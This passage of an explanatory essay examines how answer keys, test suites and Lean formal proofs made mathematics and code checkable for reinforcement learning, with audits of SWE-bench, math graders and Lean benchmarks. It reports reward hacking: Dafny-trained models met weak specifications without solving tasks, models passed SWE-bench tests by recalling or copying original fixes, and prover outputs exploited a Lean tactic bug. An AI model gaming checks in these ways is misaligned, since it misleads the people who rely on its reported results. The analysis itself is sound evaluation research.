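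4. They gave the model the text of the issue and the rewound project but not the tests. A program then applied the model's changes and ran the tests.

The third step matters most, because a test that passes both before and after the fix would reward a model for doing nothing. A test that fails before the fix and passes afterward can detect the problem. Tests that pass both times are still useful for checking whether the model has broken something else, and a typical task includes 51 of them. In 60% of tasks, though, the evidence that the model has fixed the bug comes from a single fail-to-pass test.

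The team kept about one pull request in 39, which left 2,294 tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. The team didn't have to fix any bugs or write any tests because volunteers had already done both. Jimenez and colleagues noted that the same procedure would work for any Python project on GitHub with very little human effort. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), other researchers have since extended the format to Java and other languages, to tasks that involve images, and to longer jobs.

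### Right answers that checkers reject

A correct answer key can still produce wrong verdicts if the program that compares answers with it makes mistakes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four such programs by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop after ½. Every rejection of a rewritten answer was therefore an error, and no human judge had to confirm it. The audit, which also included deliberately wrong answers, produced 307,420 verdicts.

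| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up rules from the DeepSeekMath line of work | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation, then fractions against decimals |
| Three-stage comparison of text, numbers and algebra | 87.3% | Crashed or gave no verdict; it rejected none of the answers it managed to read |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation (93% of failures) |
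| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation (74% of failures) |

The last two rows are the same software with different settings, and the two versions disagreed on half of the answers. Most of the failures came from stray spaces, line breaks and full stops, and very few from the mathematics. A programmer could fix these formatting problems in an afternoon after noticing them.

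The three-stage checker could also accept wrong answers. It accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, so an answer that was off by one passed only when the reference was 10,000 or more. This doesn't affect the AIME, whose answers never exceed 999.

Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it claims to handle, so the four percentages do not cover exactly the same answers. Excluding the 2,000 synthetic answers among the 4,990 narrows the range to between 57.5% and 88.3%. More importantly, a model does not add stray line breaks as often as Xin did, so these percentages are not the error rates of a training run.

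However, studies of real model outputs also find many false negatives. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) re-examined the grader that came with DAPO. To avoid such errors, DAPO's questions had been rewritten so that all the answers were whole numbers, which are easy to compare. But the grader looked for the answer after the word "Answer:" and often misread answers that Qwen3 models wrote as displayed formulas. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 6.28% with the original grader and 24.34% with one that could read this layout.

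Gupta and Joshi collected other measurements in their survey. Xu and colleagues rechecked 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Huang and colleagues found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, and that the checkers accepted 86 to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58% of right answers. Rule-based checkers for mathematics therefore err mostly by rejecting right answers, and the same kind of checker does far worse in nearby subjects, where people can phrase a right answer in many more ways.

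### Wrong programs that tests accept

Test suites have often been too lenient. HumanEval, the standard early benchmark for code-writing models, has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised that average to 764.1. They had ChatGPT suggest difficult inputs, altered those automatically to make many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution.

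The share of tasks that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its accepted programs had been wrong. Across 26 models, the largest drop was between 19.3% and 28.9% of the original score, depending on how many attempts each model had. In one task, ChatGPT had to return the elements shared by two lists in sorted order. Its program sorted them but then put them into a data structure that does not preserve order, and it still passed the original tests.

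The reference solutions for 18 of the 164 tasks were also faulty. One that was supposed to recognise valid dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues repaired all of these, and the repair took little effort by the standards of most fields. Generating the extra inputs took about an hour of computing per task. A selection of 16 tests per task caught nearly as many errors as the full set, which suggests that the poor choice of original tests was a bigger problem than their small number.

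### What OpenAI found in the SWE-bench family

The tests in SWE-bench came from working software projects. OpenAI doubted their quality early on, and in 2024 it had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, before it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it withdrew its support for that set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

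The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gave the 59.4% figure as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, and faulty tasks are bound to be more common among those. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it uses type information. The tests try to load a function named `get_annotation`, because the original contributor chose that name, and a solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked work that the description did not ask for. One contributor had fixed three issues in a single pull request, and the tests check all three even though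 the task describes only one.

If the 82 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. But some models passed faulty tests by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled an option from the project's release notes that the task description did not require. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

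Tests in this set can also be too weak. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Rajan in which an automated attacker, over repeated attempts, found a wrong repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of the tasks sampled. Because the attacker was looking for such repairs, this figure measures how many tasks are open to cheating, not how often honest attempts pass by mistake.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the company Scale AI released it with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI then audited it too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks,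 five to each task, and confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an earlier, independent audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That figure may be lower because it leaves out tasks whose tests are too easy to pass. Models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set, through weak tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

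OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which benchmarks its rivals can cite, but its explanation is convincing because it follows from how the tasks were made. A contributor writes a test to confirm one particular change, for maintainers who have read the discussion and can see the code, and doesn't design it to accept every other correct solution.

### Old institutions and exact answers

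Competitions and software projects had already built most of the checkers. Developers at first collected, rewrote and cleaned the material, and the audits suggest that they didn't clean it enough. This history counts against the simplest version of the investment account, in which developers chose two fields and built the checkers themselves.

The inherited-checkers explanation does not by itself show why these institutions left records that a program could use. Debating societies have also held competitions for generations, but their judges' past decisions can't be used to grade a new speech. A mathematics contest leaves a one-line answer key that applies to every future attempt. Contest organisers, like AI laboratories, had to score many attempts cheaply, and the intrinsic account is at least right that exact answers made this possible for both.

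Medicine and law also have exams with answer keys, many of them multiple choice. Big-Math could remove the options from its questions because the right option was usually a number or a formula, which can be checked without the other options. In a law exam the right option is more likely to be a sentence, and once the options are removed, a program can't check such an answer by exact match. The low figures for science questions are consistent with this.

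Even so, a field's past does not limit the quality of its checkers. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a new checker for scientific computing tasks. In a blind comparison with human judgement, it wrongly rejected 2 of 100 valid results and wrongly accepted 2 of 100 invalid ones. The sample is small, and the cases were prepared examples instead of attempts by a model in training, but few of the inherited checkers have done as well. The errors concerned numerical tolerance and whether two shapes were equivalent, so this checker, too, was built for results that a program can measure.

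## How did formal proof make mathematics checkable by machine?

Answer keys cover only final answers, so the training sets drawn from competitions left out proofs. A formal proof, however, is an argument written in a programming language so strict that a computer can check every step. Nobody has to work out the answer beforehand, because the proof contains everything the computer needs.

*AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) traces the idea of machine-checkable mathematics to the 1920s, when the mathematician David Hilbert proposed to put all of mathematics into one formal system. In the 1950s Martin Davis programmed a computer to decide statements about the addition of whole numbers. Proof assistants, which check proofs that people write, have existed since the late 1960s. Leonardo de Moura developed Lean, the proof assistant used in most recent AI work, at Microsoft Research to certify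 that code was free of bugs (Kontorovich, 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come*).

### A proof as a piece of code

Programming languages sort values into types. For example, 7 is a number and "seven" is a piece of text, and many languages reject a program that tries to divide one piece of text by another. Lean also uses types for logic. A statement is a type, and a proof of that statement is a value, or term, of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has the type corresponding to the statement. Logicians call this link between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

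Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨a, ha⟩, ⟨b, hb⟩ => ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. It takes two natural numbers, m and n, and two assumptions. The assumption `hm` is that m is even, meaning that m = 2a for some number a, and `hn` is that n is even. The conclusion is that m + n = 2c for some number c.

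The last two lines are the proof. In Lean, a proof that a suitable number exists is a pair of the number and a proof that it works. `match` opens the two pairs that the assumptions provide, which gives a number a with a proof `ha` that m = 2a, and a number b with a proof `hb` that n = 2b. The proof then builds a new pair from the number a + b and a proof that m + n = 2(a + b). For the second part, `rw` replaces m by 2a and n by 2b and multiplies out the bracket, after which both sides are 2a + 2b. If the writer had used a + b + 1 instead, the two sides would differ and Lean would report an error.

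Commands such as `rw`, called tactics, are programs that write part of the proof for the user, and some are complicated enough to contain bugs. A bug in a tactic should not make Lean accept an incorrect proof, because the tactic has to produce a term in Lean's core language, and a separate program, the kernel, checks that term. The kernel is small enough for people to inspect, and it applies the same fixed rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, however long the proof is.

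Kontorovich, a number theorist, shows why it helps to check every step. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that a 1,000-step argument is entirely right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. He would not rely on a system that wrote 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He would gladly use a system that wrote ten papers a year with formal proofs, as long as he could read the formal statements himself. Kontorovich is not a neutral judge, since he sits on an advisory board of the organisation that develops Lean, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

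### The library underneath

The proof above cites `Nat.mul_add`, a rule for multiplying out brackets that somebody else had already proved. A research theorem rests on thousands of such results. Lean users keep theirs in Mathlib, an open-source library written by hundreds of people. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, says it contains hundreds of thousands of theorems. Contributors state results as generally as they can, so that each can be used in as many later proofs as possible. For example, a single definition of a limit covers limits from one side, from both sides and at infinity. Kontorovich's colleagues complain that they can't follow the library even in their own fields, and he replies that it wasn't written for teaching.

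Much of this work was slow. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, mathematicians formalized a recent theorem of Peter Scholze's. Tan reports that a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean, not counting the proof. The library also has large gaps. Kontorovich wrote in September 2025 that he could not state most of the theorems that interested him in analytic number theory, and that the library would have to grow by orders of magnitude before he could use it for research. He estimated that mathematicians were producing new results faster than anyone was formalizing them.

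The library also needs upkeep. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, note that a set of Lean problems can stop working within months of its release because the language and the library keep changing. Mathlib had no definition of a "perfect set" when the benchmark ProofNet first appeared, so ProofNet's creators wrote their own. A later version of the benchmark uses Mathlib's definition. The two definitions are interchangeable on paper, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent before using one in place of the other.

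Language models have since made formalization much faster, and can now formalize an entire research proof in less time than experts recently needed for a single statement. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalize and verify it. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns waves, and produced the Lean version a day later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and they leave out the cost of the computing.

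### Training a prover

A prover is a model trained to write formal proofs. Its training loop resembles the one that uses answer keys, except that each task is a Lean statement instead of a question with an answer, and the kernel scores the proofs.

The loop needs far more statements than people have written in Lean, so developers have a language model translate ordinary problems (autoformalization). Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, trained on millions of such translations. The kernel cannot detect whether a translation is wrong, but a wrong translation can still be useful for training. Proving a slightly different theorem is still good practice, and AlphaProof also looked for disproofs, so it could learn from a translation that had turned a true statement into a false one. Wrong translations do more damage when they make a statement trivial, because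 the model is then rewarded for an easy proof.

Tan describes several ways the model then searches for proofs. Goedel-Prover made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems and kept the first that worked. DeepSeek-Prover explored possible steps as branches of a tree and backed out of dead ends, and its second version broke a hard problem into smaller ones. Other systems feed Lean's error messages back to the model, which then repairs its proof as a programmer would. These methods rely on the kernel to reject every failed proof, so one success among thousands of attempts is enough.

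The training program then reinforces the successful proofs. Developers also add them to the training data, so that the next version of the model can solve harder problems and produce more proofs. Goedel-Prover started from every verified proof in Mathlib, which provided both its first examples and results that its own proofs could cite.

The results improved quickly. In 2024 AlphaProof, together with a geometry system, reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. In 2025 Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold. Among openly published systems, Goedel-Prover beat the larger DeepSeek-Prover by nearly eight percentage points on standard tests. Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of competition and graduate-level problems.

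Developers can go far in a narrow subject when they have a complete set of rules for it, as they do in geometry. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives every fact that follows from a figure. Ju and Dong explain that its developers produced training data by letting the engine derive facts, adding points at random, letting it derive more, and then tracing each conclusion back to the shortest argument for it. This gave them as many theorems with proofs as they wanted, without any human examples. A later system, HAGeo, also reached gold-medal level on olympiad geometry, but it chose the extra points with fixed rules of thumb and no neural network. Much of the success in geometry therefore came from the engine. Ju and Dong note, however, that such systems rarely transfer to other subjects without substantial changes.

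Outside geometry, formal proof turned out not to be necessary for olympiad problems. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) reported that models working in ordinary language had mostly succeeded only on problems up to AIME level. Within a year, about half of the systems reported to have reached olympiad gold worked in ordinary language. Formal proof therefore can't be the main reason mathematics moved ahead of other fields.

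### The same method for software

Software tests try a program on some inputs, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. In the programming language Dafny, a developer writes a specification of what the code must do, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets it. Such proofs would solve the problem of weak tests, but someone has to write the specification, and the proofs are long. Tan cites published projects with three to ten lines of proof for each line of code.

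Tan trained openly available models on Dafny tasks with GRPO, using the verifier's result as the reward. In the first run the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this increase was reward hacking, because many specifications were too weak and the models learned to satisfy them without solving the task. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the verifier will correctly prove that it does.

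Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model see the verifier's messages and try again. The share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first gain was hacking. The second run does show that the model still made real progress with better specifications, though more slowly.

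The verifier was also useful without training. Using the same model for both, Tan compared a system that only repaired its failed proofs with one that also split tasks into parts and searched more systematically. On a pilot set of Lean software tasks, the pass rate was 46.2% for the first system and 69.2% for the second.

### Does the statement mean what it should?

The kernel can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. If the conclusion of the even-number theorem mistakenly had `1 * c` instead of `2 * c`, the theorem would hold for any two numbers, and the kernel would still accept a proof of it.

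Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined how often such faults occur in five widely used collections of Lean problems. They wrote programs that look for common mistakes and ran them on 13 versions of the collections, with 10,318 entries in total. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. Many of these warnings may be harmless. In 398 cases, the programs also produced machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

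Neither figure can be turned into an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of one benchmark, miniF2F, so the same fault can be counted several times. Half of the 398 certified findings are the 199 unsound axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom as true without proof, so a prover can "prove" the statement by citing it.

The faults can make a problem impossible or far too easy:

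| Fault | Example from the audit | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected arithmetic | For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. It also defines 2/0 as 0. | Can turn a true statement into a false one, or a hard one into an easy one |
| Contradictory assumptions | A problem required that no number below N be a period of a certain word, but 0 always counts as a period. | Anything follows, so the proof is trivial |
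| Missing part | A problem asked for an inequality and for the cases of equality. The Lean version has only the inequality. | Easier than the original |
| Error in the source | A textbook-style problem gave the wrong solution formula. | Impossible to prove |

The error in the formula is easy to confirm by hand. The problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy and gives the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The correct formula swaps x and u. For n = 1 it gives x = 1 and y = 4, which makes both sides 16. The error was in the problem before anyone translated it into Lean.

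Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove to see how scores would change. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores on ProofNet. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects on scores then partly cancel out.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one tactic report success even though the kernel had never checked the proof. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and other Lean users have released a stricter program for checking submitted proofs. A better program removes flaws of this sort for everyone.

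There is no comparable remedy for unfaithful statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to find mismatches between problems and their Lean versions, using 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of those it reported were real. It could reduce how much a person had to read, but the person still had to decide. Gupta and Joshi report a similar weakness in a training method that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with at least 99% for simple rule-based checkers. The data differ, but it seems that when the translation is unreliable, even a perfect proof checker can be less trustworthy than simply comparing answers with a key.

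A prover can also expose a bad translation by proving it too easily. In 2025, Aristotle proved the Lean version of problem 124, one of hundreds Paul Erdős left open, on its own. Nobody had noticed that the Lean version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended until the system found a trivial proof.

### When the formal and written proofs differ

Even when the formal statement is faithful, the formal proof may not match the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem and asked for a Lean version. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean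 proof established the theorem but did not confirm the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker, and its proof takes a different route. A bound on pressure and its proof also differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they say the written argument needs the same peer review as any other. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

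Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is in general harder than deciding whether a program will stop. This worst-case result does not rule out good translations of ordinary papers, just as programmers can usually tell that their own programs will stop. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to compare the lemma with its Lean version, it found the mismatch in under four minutes, though they had told it where to look.

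A mismatch of this kind hardly matters for training, because the reward depends only on the formal proof. But mathematicians who want to learn from a proof will read the written version.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They address 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. About one in eleven therefore led to a published result.

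About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 problems has one main result, that is roughly 156 formal proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten results OpenAI released in August all came with complete Lean proofs. On that assumption, the number of formal proofs grew about fifteenfold in two months, but the number of results grew faster.

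Within a day, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that it discovered the issues in an internal audit. A formal version of the same argument would expose this kind of sign error.

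Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Some of the problems were so specific that some mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the model did choose them, the share of problems solved is weaker evidence of how it would do on problems that people care about.

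Outside checking has been slow partly because the papers are hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (ACS Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. A Lean proof would settle whether such a result is true, but it would not make the paper clearer. Lean also does not check whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

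OpenAI handled its next results differently. In late October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain problems whose solutions are easy to check. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom had helped to formulate the hypothesis, would examine the disproof, and that OpenAI published the Lean version at their request. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has withheld that 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it. So people still check the most important results even when a formal proof exists, but they can focus on whether the statement is the right one and what the argument teaches, rather than looking for a mistake on every page.

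### What had to exist before anyone could build the checker

People had to build the tools that let machines check proofs. De Moura and his colleagues wrote Lean, and hundreds of people wrote Mathlib. Kontorovich's complaint is good evidence of how much depended on that work. In 2025 he could not state most theorems of analytic number theory in Lean, because nobody had formalized the material they depend on. Analytic number theory follows the same logic as algebra, so the amount of work people had done in each branch explains the difference better than the nature of mathematics does.

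The work succeeded, however, because mathematics has features that most fields lack. Mathematicians already agreed on what counts as a valid step, and logicians had reduced those steps to a few rules. Whether a theorem is true depends only on its definitions and axioms, so a computer can check it without observing the world. A theorem also stays proved, so each contribution to Mathlib makes later ones easier.

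Software shares some of these features. An engineer can specify exactly what a compiler or a cryptographic routine should do, and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use formally verified code. But Tan's models exploited gaps in the specifications of even small exercises, and nobody could write a complete specification of an easy-to-use calendar. Spending more on the kernel would not help, because someone first has to decide what "easy to use" means.

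The checkability of formal proof is therefore largely something people built, though mathematics was unusually well suited to it. Formal proof also came too late to explain mathematics' early lead in RLVR, because that lead relied on answer keys. It becomes more important as models move on to open problems, where no answer key exists and people need to prepare only a formal statement in advance.

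## Why did developers build checkers for mathematics and code first?

By the time OpenAI trained o1, other people had written the answer keys and test suites that training with checkable rewards needs. But programs can also check who has won a game of chess or whether a school timetable has a clash, and these checkers have no effect on a language model until a developer decides to train with them. The investment account is about that decision, so it depends on why laboratories started with mathematics and code.

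### Karpathy's change of mind

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy attributed the uneven abilities of language models to how easily they can practise each task. He added a second cause in April 2026, at a conference held by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In the transcript, Sequoia's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he attributes the pattern to "some kind of combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" He says laboratories build more environments for skills with more economic value, and his main example is code. He thinks there are probably many other tasks that they could verify but have left out because the skills aren't useful enough.

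Verifiability doesn't easily explain one of his examples. He tells a model that he wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Leading models tell him to walk, even though they can rework 100,000 lines of code. A program could check for the one-word answer, "drive", so the mistake can't come from a lack of checkability. But this is only one question, and nobody would expect a laboratory to have trained on it.

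GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, and many people took this for general progress. Karpathy said that someone at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining text. He had read this on the internet, so it is hearsay. If it is right, a developer's choice made the difference, because chess was just as checkable before. However, that choice concerned pretraining text and involved no checker or reward. The example therefore supports the view that developers decide what models are good at, but it supports the explanation that they do this through pretraining data at least as strongly as the explanation that they do it by building checkers.

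In a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) stated the commercial motive more strongly, writing that revenue and market size dictate what labs put into reinforcement learning, though he was still not fully satisfied with the explanation.

Karpathy also published a longer summary, which MarketNews reposted. It contains a formula in which a model's strength in a field is roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Because the factors are multiplied, a field with zero verifiability would get zero, however much a laboratory cared about it. Karpathy did not write the formula himself; in a note that bubbles.town (2026) reproduces, he explains that he had a language model write the summary. But in the talk, he said that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggested that a panel of model judges could probably grade writing reasonably well.

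### What laboratories buy

The interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026 give the best view of how laboratories choose training environments. Mathematics and code still had the most environments, but demand for ones that simulate office work was growing. A supplier might build a copy of Excel, ask the model for a table of revenue by region, and have a grader compare the table with a reference solution. Another might imitate the terminal that financial firms use to look up market data, and check the growth rates that the model returns.

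Suppliers have multiplied to meet this demand. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites to train its ChatGPT Agent. At the usual price, two hundred of them would cost about $4 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Coding environments were in the highest demand. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed start-ups just to turn the start-ups' private code into training tasks.

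Prices have risen at the top of the market. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese report on a July 2026 podcast by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says laboratories will pay more than $10,000 for one of the best coding tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees had called $20,000 possible but rare.

| What the laboratory buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Mostly $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
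| One top coding task | More than $10,000 | 许 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, from one interviewee |
| A contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |

A laboratory that wants to keep an environment from its rivals pays about four to five times as much for exclusive rights.

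Total spending is much less certain than these prices. Anthropic had only discussed spending over $1 billion on environments, and it may have spent more or less. 许 gives the podcast's estimate that the leading laboratories' combined budgets for this kind of data would exceed $10 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. If both figures are right, the leading laboratories together spend about as much on training tasks in a year as Anthropic spends on computing in three months.

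An executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

More money doesn't automatically produce good checkers. Barber and Denain's interviewees said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, since somebody has to make sure they don't hand the work to a language model and that their tasks are properly verified. One researcher complained of a "large amount of useless bad environments" from suppliers who had an AI system write a buggy copy of a website and then sold it.

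### Project Mercury

When a laboratory can't collect its tasks from the internet, it has to pay experts, as OpenAI did for investment banking. According to El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, OpenAI had more than 100 former bankers in a programme code-named Mercury. They came from firms such as JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs and earned $150 an hour. Applicants had a chatbot interview of about 20 minutes, then took a test on financial statements and another on building financial models, the spreadsheets bankers use to work out what a deal is worth.

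Each participant was expected to deliver one such spreadsheet a week, for example for a stock market listing or a restructuring, along with a plainly worded prompt asking for it. A reviewer sent back comments, and the participant fixed any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems. The spreadsheets had to follow the industry's conventions, down to the width of the margins and italics for percentages.

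A program can check the italics and whether the totals agree. It can't so easily check whether the forecast of next year's sales is sensible, so OpenAI relied on the bankers and the reviewer for that. How OpenAI uses the results isn't public. They could serve as answer keys for reinforcement learning, or as examples for the model to imitate, and imitation needs no checker. So Mercury is good evidence that OpenAI will pay for expert material in a valuable field, but weaker evidence that it has found a way to make banking checkable.

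### Why code was worth it

The most obvious motive for starting with code is revenue. 许 reports that coding accounts for more than 70% of what the leading laboratories earn from customers who pay by usage. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with steadily bringing in business customers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

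These revenue figures better explain why laboratories keep investing in code than why they started. Anthropic focused on coding before most of the revenue arrived, so it can only have acted on a forecast. Customers also pay for coding models because the models are good at coding, which is what needs explaining.

In-house expertise better explains why developers started with mathematics and code. People who build language models write code themselves, so they can judge programming tasks without hiring anyone, whereas OpenAI had to recruit a hundred bankers to judge finance tasks. Barber and Denain name direct expertise, for example in AI research, as one reason laboratories build some environments themselves. Doing so also lets laboratories avoid a supplier's profit margin and keep their priorities secret.

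Laboratories also want coding models for their own research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would help build better AI. By his account, Anthropic claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan would want an excellent coding model even if no customer paid for one. Google DeepMind's purchases fit the same motive, since Kourabi and Patel report that it has been particularly interested in environments for machine-learning work.

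This is strong evidence that laboratories had reasons to favour code, but those reasons apply much less well to mathematics. Few businesses pay for solutions to competition problems. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of the market, and a founder said that mathematical skills don't transfer as well to other work. According to Kourabi and Patel, laboratories began with mathematics because the problems are easy to grade.

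### The price of 1,000 tasks

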